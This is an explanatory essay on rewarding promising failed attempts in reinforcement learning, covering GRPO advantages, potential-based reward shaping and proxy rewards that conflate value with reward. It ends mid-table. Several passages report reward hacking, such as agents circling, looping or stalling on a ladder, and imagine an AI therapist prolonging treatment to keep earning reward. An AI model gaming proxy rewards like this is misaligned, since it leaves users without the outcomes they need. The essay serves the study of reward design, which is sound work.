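# Rewarding promising but unsuccessful attempts when training AI systems

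## Why would an overseer reward an attempt that failed?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and a training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it particularly for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. An empty file therefore gets the same score as a program with one wrong character. An overseer who thinks some failures are closer to success than others has to add something to this score, usually partial credit, which is any reward above the minimum for a failed attempt.

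An "overseer" is the person, test program or other model that does the scoring. The "policy" is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. An "attempt" is one complete output or run.

### Eight zeros

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used procedure, the policy writes a group of attempts at the same problem and the overseer scores each one. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Some runs in *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web search, used 24 problems per training step with 16 attempts at each, and others used 384 problems with 8 attempts at each.

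Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves, so training can't reinforce one attempt without discouraging others.

Now suppose that all eight fail. Every score is 0, the average is 0, and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The policy does not change at all. It has not even become less likely to repeat what it just did. (Eight successes also produce no update, but there the policy had little left to learn.)

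On hard problems, every attempt in a group often fails. A policy that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts in a group about 92 percent of the time. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four attempts from one training run on school mathematics problems. Every attempt was wrong in 54.75 percent of the groups.

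Developers often discard such a group and draw another problem, a technique known as dynamic sampling. *ZGCM-1* describes doing this, and Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, found the technique in six of seven open-source training frameworks. Pan counted the code that frameworks ship, so the count doesn't show how many users turn the technique on, but the maintainers of six separate projects evidently thought the problem was worth addressing.

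There is a reasonable case for rewarding only successful attempts. If groups of attempts that all fail or all succeed drop out, training concentrates on problems the policy sometimes solves, which are plausibly the ones it is ready to learn from. Skill may then spread to harder problems. But it may not, and a problem the policy never solves contributes nothing by itself, however many attempts the developers run. Partial credit lets them get some use out of those attempts.

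*ExecCritic* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to repair software, uses a graded reward. A missing or invalid repair earns 0, a usable repair that fails a chosen test earns 0.1, one that passes that test but not the full official suite earns 0.2, and full success earns 1.0. If seven of eight failed repairs earn 0.1 and one earns 0.2, the average is 0.1125. The better failure then has an advantage of +0.0875 and the others have −0.0125, so the policy updates even though no repair fully succeeded.

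How far it moves depends on whether the training procedure also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, as the standard form of GRPO does. In this group the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the division turns +0.0875 into roughly +2.65. A full success scoring 1.0 among seven attempts at 0.1 would also come out at +2.65, so when no attempt succeeds, the best failure is reinforced as strongly as a solution would have been. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, suspect that this amplification explains why partial credit sped up the early part of their GRPO training and did less under a procedure without the division. An overseer who keeps partial credit low to limit the harm from mistaken rewards should check whether the division is applied.

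### Skinner's pigeons

Animal trainers met the same difficulty much earlier. In 1953, the psychologist B. F. Skinner described how to get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its box. A trainer who rewards only a peck may wait hours, days or weeks for one. Skinner fed the hungry bird as soon as it turned slightly toward the spot, from anywhere in the box. Once the bird turned often, he withheld food until it also moved a little in the right direction. After that he fed it only for standing closer, then only for moving its head forward, and finally only when its beak touched the spot. The process usually took two or three minutes.

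Skinner called this reinforcing successive approximations, and psychologists call it shaping. He remarked that the final behaviour is very unlikely at the outset and in some cases may have zero probability. Reward can strengthen only what the animal does, so rewarding only the peck doesn't help a bird that never pecks. Giving food for turning works because the bird already turns, and turning more often makes it more likely to take the next step.

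Two features of Skinner's procedure carry over to AI training. First, he set the standard relative to the bird's current behaviour. When he taught a pigeon to hold its head high, he rewarded only heights a little above the usual, and the whole range shifted upward, much as a group's average score rises as the policy improves. Second, he withdrew rewards as the bird progressed. Once turning was common, he stopped giving food for turning alone.

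Pecking may have been a lucky choice, though. Skinner noticed that the peck tends to appear ready-made once the head is close enough. About fifteen years later, Brown and Jenkins used no shaping. They lit up a key and then delivered grain whatever the bird did. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Shaping directed the pecking more quickly, but the bird already had much of the behavior. A language model has likewise already learned a great deal from its earlier training on text, so fast progress under partial credit doesn't necessarily mean that the credit built the skill.

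### A hint or a new task

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), calls the problem "sparse reward" in an essay on reward engineering. His example is an agent that has to write an email. Almost every string of characters is nonsense, so almost all attempts are equally terrible. One remedy is to make the reward easier to earn, so that small rewards lead the agent towards the behaviour the overseer wants. Typical methods that Christiano lists include partial credit for behaviours that look promising, careful reward shaping, artificially high discount rates (which make distant rewards count for little), and adjustments that let small victories affect learning although they do not matter in themselves. He acknowledges that all of these are central to practical reinforcement learning.

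Christiano disputes, at least conceptually, that the overseer should change the reward function to get this effect. In his view, the task stays the same and the extra reward is a hint about how to do it. The training procedure may mostly optimise the hint at first, but it should gradually shift to the actual reward. For example, the training reward could be (1 − w) × actual reward + w × hint, with w starting near 1 and falling to 0. Partial credit is just one kind of hint. Demonstrations of successful behaviour are another, and Christiano hoped for learning algorithms that would work out for themselves how to use any kind of side information.

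Some arithmetic brings out why the distinction matters. Imagine one policy whose programs always pass 84 percent of the tests and never all of them. Imagine another whose programs pass everything half the time and nothing the other half. If the fraction of tests passed is the permanent reward, the first policy earns 0.84 and the second 0.5, and training favours the one that never delivers a working program. Under the outcome reward they earn 0 and 0.5. A hint that fades to nothing ends with the second ranking. (Fading is not the only safeguard, since certain kinds of extra reward provably leave the best behaviour unchanged even if the overseer never withdraws them.)

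Fading out a hint changes later rewards but does not undo what the policy has already learned from it. If the hint led the policy into a dead end, all eight attempts will score zero again when the real reward returns. Li and colleagues tried a version of this schedule, rewarding the fraction of tests passed for the first 256 of 768 training steps and the outcome afterwards. The resulting model solved 40.6 percent of test problems on a single try, the same as a model trained on the outcome reward throughout. This counts only mildly against fading, because the switch was abrupt and fading is meant mainly for problems that no attempt has solved yet. In this setting, the run on outcome reward alone solved 2,702 of 3,521 training problems in at least one sampled attempt. Still, the result does not support the idea that a hint is harmless and helpful as long as it is temporary.

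### What "promising" can mean

All of this assumes that the overseer can tell a promising failure from a hopeless one. An overseer who calls a failed program promising may mean that it meets part of the requirement, that it resembles a known solution, or that it makes later success more likely. A problem that Li and colleagues use as a case study shows that a program can have one of these properties without another.

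The problem gives a grid of whole numbers and requires a second grid, in which each cell holds the product of all the *other* cells in the original grid, modulo 12345 (the remainder after division by 12345). One of the policy's attempts multiplied all the numbers together, then divided by each one in turn. This method is sound in principle, but the product becomes enormous on a large grid, and the program ran out of time after passing 84 percent of the tests.

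The usual solution avoids division by keeping a running product of everything before a cell and another of everything after it, then multiplying the two. Suppose a second program does this but mistakenly includes the cell itself in one of the products, so it fails nearly every test. Suppose a third takes a different but valid approach. It splits off the factors 3, 5 and 823, whose product is 12345 and which prevent ordinary division in this arithmetic, and handles them separately, but it stops before the last step.

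If an overseer judges attempts by the share of the requirement they meet, the dividing program wins easily. Overseers of coding tasks find this measure the most convenient, since the tests already exist and the score is just the fraction passed.

The running-product program ranks first if attempts are scored by their resemblance to a known solution. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used this type of reward to train a model to repair real software. A badly formatted answer scored −1, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1 according to how closely its text matched a human developer's change. The trained model resolved 41.0 percent of the 500 issues in a standard test set. The model also learned more from this reward than from one that counted only exact matches. The average exact-match score stayed near zero to the end of training, because two people rarely write the same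 repair. The comparison omits the most useful alternative, a reward based on whether the repaired software works, which is expensive to check at that scale. Wei and colleagues concede that their measure may keep a model from exploring different solutions that work equally well. The factoring program would score poorly because it differs from the known solution, while a program that copied the solution's long, routine parts but left out the one loop that matters would score well.

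The remaining meaning, a better chance of later success, is the one an overseer has reason to care about, and from here on the unqualified word "promise" will refer to it. An overseer could estimate it by giving the failed program back to the policy a hundred times and counting how often the policy produces a working version. If that happens 60 times, compared with once in a hundred when the policy starts from nothing, the program has raised the chance of success by 59 percentage points. The running-product program might raise it that much. The factoring program might too for a policy strong enough in number theory, but it might be worthless to a weaker one. The dividing program probably has little promise, since it needs a different method. Because promise in this sense depends on which policy continues the work, an overseer can't determine it by inspecting the program alone.

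Measuring promise in this way takes many further attempts for each failure, so overseers use measures that need less computation. Li and colleagues examined how often the simplest of these, the number of tests passed, is misleading. They collected 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed, and had a language model compare each failure with a correct program and label it as helpful (close to correct, fixable with small changes) or harmful (a different core method, a trick fitted to the tests, or too slow). Both kinds were present in 318 of the groups, and in 116 of those, a harmful attempt passed more tests than any helpful one.

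I have some doubts about these labels. They come from a comparison with one correct program, and "different core method" counts as harmful, so the factoring program would probably have been labeled harmful. The study therefore measures partly how test scores differ from resemblance to that program, and only partly how they differ from promise. I would not read 116 in 318 as the rate at which test scores misjudge promise, but I doubt the true rate is near zero. *Beyond Binary* (2026) also found that the raw fraction of tests passed, used as the only reward, did worse than the outcome reward, especially on the harder benchmarks.

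### Reinforcing, keeping and learning from a failure

Suppose the overseer has the running-product program, believes in it, and is right. It still does not follow that the overseer should reward it.

Reinforcing the program means giving it partial credit so that training makes similar programs more likely. GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same advantage, so the mistake that ruined the program becomes more likely along with the plan that made it promising. Training also changes the policy itself, which can affect the model's attempts at later problems.

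The overseer can instead keep the program as a starting point. The policy sees its earlier attempt, perhaps with the failed tests attached, and tries to fix it. If the program turns out to be a dead end, the overseer can throw it away and has lost only some computing time, so an error of judgement does much less harm here than under reinforcement. The drawbacks are that the policy itself doesn't change, so no improvement lasts, and that a model can read only so much text at once. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of repeated prompting on hard programming problems and filled the available space after several hundred to a thousand or so attempts. They also found that the method worked considerably better when they kept only the error reports and dropped the failed programs.

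That suggests learning from the failure without rewarding it, and Hübotter and colleagues built a training method on the idea. After a failed attempt, the model receives feedback, such as an error message or a failed test, and uses it to reassess its original answer without writing a new one. At each point in the text, the method compares the probabilities the model gives to possible continuations with and without the feedback. Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the feedback toward those it gives with the feedback. For the running-product program, a test report showing every answer too large by a factor of the cell's own value could make the faulty line less probable and leave the rest unchanged. The method needs no successful attempt to get started, and on nine very hard programming problems it found a solution in 53.2 percent of cases, against 41.5 percent for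 plain repeated sampling with the same number of attempts. It does need informative feedback and a model able to use it. With the smallest model in one of their comparisons, it did worse than GRPO.

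## Can progress be rewarded without changing which behaviour is best?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A beginner that keeps falling over will rarely reach a distant goal, so in their first experiments they also rewarded the program for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned reward whenever it was approaching the goal and lost none when it was riding away. They remarked that the reward function actually rewarded this behaviour (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

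An overseer who gives partial credit to promising failures is also rewarding progress, and runs the same risk that collecting partial credit could bring the system more reward than succeeding.

The mistake is just as harmful with more recent training methods. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid to a goal in the far corner. On the easier of two tasks, all ten agents rewarded only at the goal learned to reach it. Another twenty agents, ten on each task, also received a bonus like the bicycle's, which rewarded getting closer but had no penalty for moving away. None of the twenty learned the task, and in nearly every test they went round in loops.

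### Charging for the way back

The obvious repair is to charge for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what the charge has to be. The designer gives every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(s) for how close it seems to success. This is the potential function. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus a shaping reward of

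F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of delayed rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so γ = 1 means no discounting. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever values the designer picks for Φ. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy come out best in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment has no other safe choice.

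Klassen's slides contain a small example in which four places lie in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Every move loses 1 point, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the overseer adds 3 points for each forward move between places, a forward move earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so stepping forward and back earns 1 in total. An agent that goes straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, but it could eventually earn more by stepping back and forth forever.

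If the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip therefore earns −2, the same as it would without a bonus.

The general proof needs only addition. Suppose an attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on until it ends in s_T. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

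The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every other state in the middle. Only the two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, this leaves −Φ(s₀). (In a task that never ends, the factor γᵀ makes the other term go to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.) The agent cannot influence −Φ(s₀), because s₀ is where it starts. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

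With discounting, the shaping rewards within a loop can still add up to a small positive amount, but unlike in the bicycle example, looping doesn't raise the agent's total. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent steps from a state with potential −6 to one with potential −3 and back. The step out earns 0.9 × (−3) + 6 = 3.3. The step back earns 0.9 × (−6) + 3 = −2.4, which counts as −2.16 because it comes a step later. The loop therefore earns 1.14, but it also delays everything that follows by two steps. Without the loop, the agent would have collected shaping rewards worth 6 between this state and the end. After the loop, those are worth only 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, and 4.86 + 1.14 = 6. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that single steps around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total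 by looping.

The rough argument for the converse is that a bonus without a potential function behind it will add up to different totals on two routes between the same two states. In some environment, the task's own reward favours the route with the smaller bonus, but by less than the difference in bonuses, so the bonus reverses the ranking. Bahrpeyma cautions that this result rules out other forms only for designers who want a guarantee in every environment, and that other safe constructions exist for those who can assume more. One of them, from *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), uses the learner's own estimates to correct the bonus at each step so that a worse action never overtakes a better one. By Bahrpeyma's account, it kept the benefit of exploration bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game, where earlier corrections in the potential-based style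 did no better than leaving the bonus out. Its guarantee depends on training settling into stable policies, which a designer can't know in advance.

### Finished failures still tie

Because of the cancellation, an overseer with a batch of failed attempts can't use the total reward for progress to tell the promising ones from the hopeless ones. Suppose a language model is writing a program. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and Φ is the chance that the policy will get from there to a working program. Φ starts at 0.01. One attempt develops a nearly correct plan, which raises Φ to 0.6, but then makes a mistake in the last line. Another attempt is hopeless throughout, and Φ stays at 0.01. Both fail, and Φ is zero once an attempt has ended, so the total reward for progress is −0.01 in both cases.

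With γ = 1, the better attempt receives +0.59 as it makes progress and −0.6 at the end. The hopeless attempt receives nothing until the end, when it gets −0.01, so both total −0.01. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, they all score −0.01, so the average is −0.01 and every advantage is zero, as it was without the shaping reward.

Potential-based shaping moves credit to an earlier point in the attempt. A training procedure that scores each step separately can use this, because the steps that raised Φ earned 0.59 and the step that ruined the program lost 0.6. Step-level advantages build on the same idea. But a procedure that uses only each attempt's total gains nothing from any choice of Φ, since the total doesn't depend on what happened between the start and the end.

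An overseer could leave the final potential in place, so that the promising failure keeps its 0.6 as partial credit, but this gives up the guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. The total now changes by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out, the final state depends on the policy, so maximising the new total is a different problem from maximising the old one. This is unavoidable, because ranking one finished failure above another means rewarding something other than success.

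Rewarding progress may still be worth doing even if it changes which behaviour is best, and the harm it can do is limited. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns between 0 and c. A policy with success rate p then has an average reward between p and p + (1 − p)c, so it can outrank a policy that succeeds more often only if their success rates differ by less than c. In *ExecCritic*, where the best failure earns 0.2, a policy that always produces that failure would beat one that succeeds 15 percent of the time and otherwise earns nothing, but not one that succeeds 25 percent of the time. This limit applies to the average reward, so it holds less firmly when the training procedure divides by each group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences among failures.

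Bonuses that the agent can collect only once, for reaching a milestone, also change the objective. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on generated reward functions, notes that the agent can't accumulate such a bonus through repetition, but that the bonus can still change which of two attempts earns more. For example, an agent might make a detour to collect one. Bonuses that the agent earns at every step are worse, because they can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

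Time limits cause a more technical problem, because training procedures often cut an attempt off after a fixed number of steps, before it reaches a real end state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) argues that the potential must be zero at the cutoff too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential unchanged there and accepted a small error. Their attempts lasted up to 324 steps with γ = 0.99, and 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04, so the discounted potential left over at the cutoff was at most 4 percent of the largest potential. With γ = 1, the leftover potential is not discounted, and an agent can gain reward by being in a promising position when time runs out.

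### A first guess about value

The theorem covers which policy is best once learning is complete, but not whether shaping helps an agent learn that policy. A result from 2003 makes this second question easier to think about.

Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking a certain action in a certain state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward, while the other doesn't but starts with each Q-value higher by Φ(s). After each experience, a learner corrects its old estimate by a fraction of the gap between that estimate and a new one based on the reward and the next state. For the first learner, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to this gap. For the second, the higher starting Q-values add the same amount, with γΦ(s′) coming from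 the estimate for the new state and −Φ(s) from the estimate for the old one. The two learners therefore make the same corrections as long as they have the same experiences.

The two learners also behave in the same way, because Φ(s) raises the Q-values of all actions in a state equally, and nearly all learners choose between actions by the differences in their Q-values. Wiewiora proved this for learners that store a separate number for every state and action. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks, which change many estimates at once. A potential that also depends on the action would favour some actions over others, and *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent then has to correct for this when choosing.

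On this view, a potential function is the designer's first guess about how much reward each state leads to. Experience gradually overwrites the guess, so a bad one is tolerable in the long run. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it takes potentials from a model that interprets images and text, since the best policies stay the same even if that model is wrong. But a bad guess can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora recalled earlier findings that when initial values are too low, the time a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without chance, initial values that are too high keep the growth polynomial.

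The best choice for Φ(s) is the reward that the best policy would collect from s onward. With this choice, every best action earns exactly zero after shaping and every other action earns less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for success, with no discounting, Φ(s) is the best policy's chance of succeeding from s. This is nearly the same as promise, except that the best policy continues from s instead of the current one. An overseer who could easily measure promise would have an excellent potential function, but overseers lack an easy way to measure it.

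Even perfect potentials don't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave them to an agent on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only its initial Q-values. The agent learned quickly when these were all 0, but when they were all +1 or all −1, it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. They explain that when the values start at +1, every action turns out worse than its initial value, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps many times. When they start at −1, almost any action turns out better than its initial value, so the agent may settle on a poor one that it happened to try early.

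Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it raises or lowers the reward for every step before the last, so it can make up for badly chosen initial values or for a task that penalises each step. They tested this on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 at each step. The potential was the car's speed. Only two of the constants they tried let the agent solve the task reliably, and the better one cancelled the penalty for each step.

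Discounting can also make the shaping reward for a small improvement negative. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, this happens for any improvement smaller than about 0.005. The threshold rises with the potential, to about 0.009 at a potential of 0.9, so an agent that advances in very small steps is penalised more for each one as it nears the goal. Müller and Kudenko show that a smoothly varying potential can't entirely prevent such mistakes.

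Khabibullaev and Dandekar's other experiments show how much the choice of potential matters. In their harder task, a line of lava with a single gap crosses the grid, and stepping into the lava ends the attempt. They compared no shaping with two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest safe path. They ran each of the three setups ten times, with an agent that saw only a seven-by-seven area around itself.

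| Shaping reward | Average success after training | Early attempts ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest safe path | 93% | 28.9% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning because the unshaped agent had trouble finding the gap. In five unshaped runs, 88 percent of the attempts that ran out of time never crossed the line. The straight-line potential, which points through the lava toward the goal, had no detectable benefit.

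The extra deaths have a different cause, which affects both potentials. The potential is −1 at the start and has to be 0 wherever an attempt ends, including in the lava. An agent halfway to the goal by straight-line distance immediately gains about 0.5 by stepping into the lava, whereas the best step towards the goal gains about 0.12. Dying and succeeding bring the same shaping total over a whole attempt, so the theorem holds, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this. Keeping the best policies unchanged would therefore do little to protect an agent that acts in the real world while it is learning.

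On the easier task, with a five-by-five view, even the shortest-path potential did harm: three of ten agents got stuck in loops and never learned, while every agent without shaping learned. The most likely cause seemed to be the small bonus that a negative potential gives at every step, but when Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty, two of ten agents still failed. They leave the cause open. The experiments used only two small grids and one training algorithm, so the numbers won't carry over to other settings, but they show that two bonuses with the same best policy can lead to very different results in training.

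### Shrinking the extra reward over time

If a bonus doesn't fit the potential form, an overseer can phase it out, as Christiano's hint proposal does. Behboudian and colleagues turned this into a method called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes the method as reducing the shaping rewards during training so that the original objective applies again by the end.

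In theory, a bonus that fades to zero is safer than a permanent one. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) shows that a permanent bonus can change a policy's total discounted reward by up to the size of the bonus divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of only 0.01 per step can add up to 1, which in many tasks is as much as the reward for a whole success. If the bonus instead falls in a straight line to zero, the training reward equals the true reward from then on. The paper adds that fading does not undo earlier training, so an agent that has learned to circle will still be circling when the bonus runs out. The paper compared the permanent and fading bonuses on only one random seed, where they gave similar results.

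Some developers also phase out potential-based rewards, even though the theorem makes this unnecessary. *PhysEDA* (2026), a framework for designing electronic circuits, lowers the weight of its shaping term from 1 to 0 over 200 rounds of training. It argues that because training is finite, strong early shaping can outweigh the task's own reward and steer the policy to states that score well only on the potential. In a shorter run of 100 rounds, the schedule did no better than a small fixed weight.

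Changing the weight during an attempt brings back the bicycle's problem. If an agent receives 0.6 for reaching a promising state and the overseer then halves the weight, the agent loses only 0.3 when it leaves, so it gains 0.3 without making progress. Bahrpeyma gives a condition that prevents this, based on a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko. The potential can change as often as the designer likes, but the penalty for leaving a state must use the same version of the potential as the reward for reaching it. Changing the weight only between attempts satisfies this condition.

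### When the hint becomes the goal

To use a potential function or a fading bonus, an overseer has to know which part of the reward is the goal and which is the hint. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when the two get mixed. It begins with an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them. If she dislikes them and only wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream instead. The assistant can't tell which is true from her choice alone.

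Their main example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. Success takes it to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and then sends it back to the common state. To get the highest average reward per step, the agent should always move.

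Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Its total reward is 0 − 1 + 100 = 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the overseer considers the intermediate state promising and uses a proxy reward that gives 5 there instead of −1. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere else, and 5 is only a twentieth of the reward at the goal.

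| Behaviour | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on to the goal | about 1.03 | about 0.97 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 5 | −1 |

Under the proxy reward, staying is almost five times as good as finishing, although it is the worst thing the agent can do under the true reward. Even a much smaller reward for the intermediate state would cause this problem. Marklund and colleagues prove a condition in the extended version of their paper which implies that staying scores higher than finishing once the intermediate state's reward exceeds about 0.99, less than a hundredth of the reward for success. Each visit to the goal involves about a hundred steps of waiting, so a small reward at every step adds up to more than a large reward that comes so rarely.

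A potential function would have prevented this. If the agent earned 5 extra on entering the intermediate state and lost 5 on leaving it, staying would earn nothing extra and would average −1, while moving on would still average 0.97. The problem comes from repeatedly rewarding the agent for being in a promising state, when the overseer meant to reward it for getting there.

Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward with value. The value V\* of a state measures how much reward the best policy can expect to collect from there onward, relative to its long-run average. In the example, the value of the intermediate state is about 97 higher than that of the common state, and the value of the goal about 99 higher. The intermediate state is nearly as valuable as the goal because the goal is one certain step away, yet its own reward is negative. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward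 r with V\* if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants are there because rescaling a reward or adding the same amount everywhere doesn't affect which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. It would be 0 for an overseer who rewarded only ends and is 1 for one who rewards every state by its prospects. The proxy that pays 5 has a β of about 0.06, and with these values of M and ε, anything much above 0.02 is enough to make the agent stay.

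Theorem 1 generalises the example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy gets a true average of −1, the lowest possible. The proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β². These requirements are stricter than necessary. For the proxy that gives 5, M would have to be about 2,400, but the failure already occurred with an M of 100.

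A common alternative to writing a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to their answers. The standard fitting method assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. Marklund and colleagues think it more plausible that people also consider where a clip ends, just as someone choosing between two cars thinks about how each will age. In their model, a clip's appeal is the reward it contains plus the value of its final state, and the larger the difference in appeal between two clips, the more often a person chooses the more appealing one.

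Theorem 2 covers the case where people choose in this way but the fitting method assumes they don't. When two single steps begin in the same state, the starting state contributes the same reward to both, so the person compares only the values of the states they lead to. The fitting method attributes the whole difference to reward. Given unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation, with β = 1. Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. The agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the intermediate state whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01 that threshold is about 1.01, so for practically any goal worth reaching, the agent will stay in the intermediate state instead of pursuing the goal. Longer clips contain more actual reward and lead to a mixture of reward and value, but Theorem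 1 shows that a mixture can be enough to cause this problem.

When an overseer asks people which of two failed attempts is better, a sensible person will pick the more promising one, meaning the one that came closer to success. That answer is correct and useful. The error comes later, when the training procedure treats closeness to success as desirable in itself.

An environment is prone to this failure when it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose own reward is well below average. Marklund and colleagues find both in Montezuma's Revenge. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward had to use a ladder in that game to reach a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and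 stopped the reward. In another game, Private Eye, the agent kept moving back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, sometimes jumping at him and missing. It was apparently being rewarded for almost catching him. Marklund and colleagues count that as a separate fault, since a missed jump resembles success but doesn't bring the agent closer to it.

They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by having patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the system were rewarded by comparing transcripts, it might earn reward for each short success and would earn no more once the patient was cured. It could therefore keep asking for one-minute efforts for years.

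The theorems cover much less than this. Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value, although they expect anticipated reward to influence it heavily. They also cite a 2024 result by Knox and colleagues that suggests a way to avoid the problem. Rewarding each action by how it compares with the best available one, instead of each state by its prospects, keeps the best policies the same. In experiments, however, agents did poorly when that comparison was only approximate.

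The risk of rewarding an AI system for stalling depends largely on how its training assigns reward. A model that writes one program and receives one score can collect partial credit only once per attempt, so its success rate falls by at most c. An agent that works on a research problem for weeks and is rewarded for each promising interim report is much closer to the three-state example, because its reports can stay promising for as long as the problem is unsolved.

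## When does partial credit speed up learning, and when does it stall it?

If no failure earns more than c, partial credit can reverse the ranking of two policies only when their success rates differ by less than c. This limit doesn't cover how long training takes to find the highest-scoring policy, and real training stops after hundreds or thousands of updates. Partial credit can keep a policy producing half-finished answers for longer than that, even when a full solution would earn more. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out when this happens.

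### Probability times advantage

A language model in effect gives every possible output a score, and outputs with higher scores are more probable. (An output's probability is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.) In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, training changes an output's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The rate depends on probability because the model learns from its own outputs, and it rarely produces improbable ones.

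Suppose the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8, and everything else earns −1. If their probabilities are 0.01, 0.3 and 0.69, the average reward is 0.01 + 0.24 − 0.69 = −0.44.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
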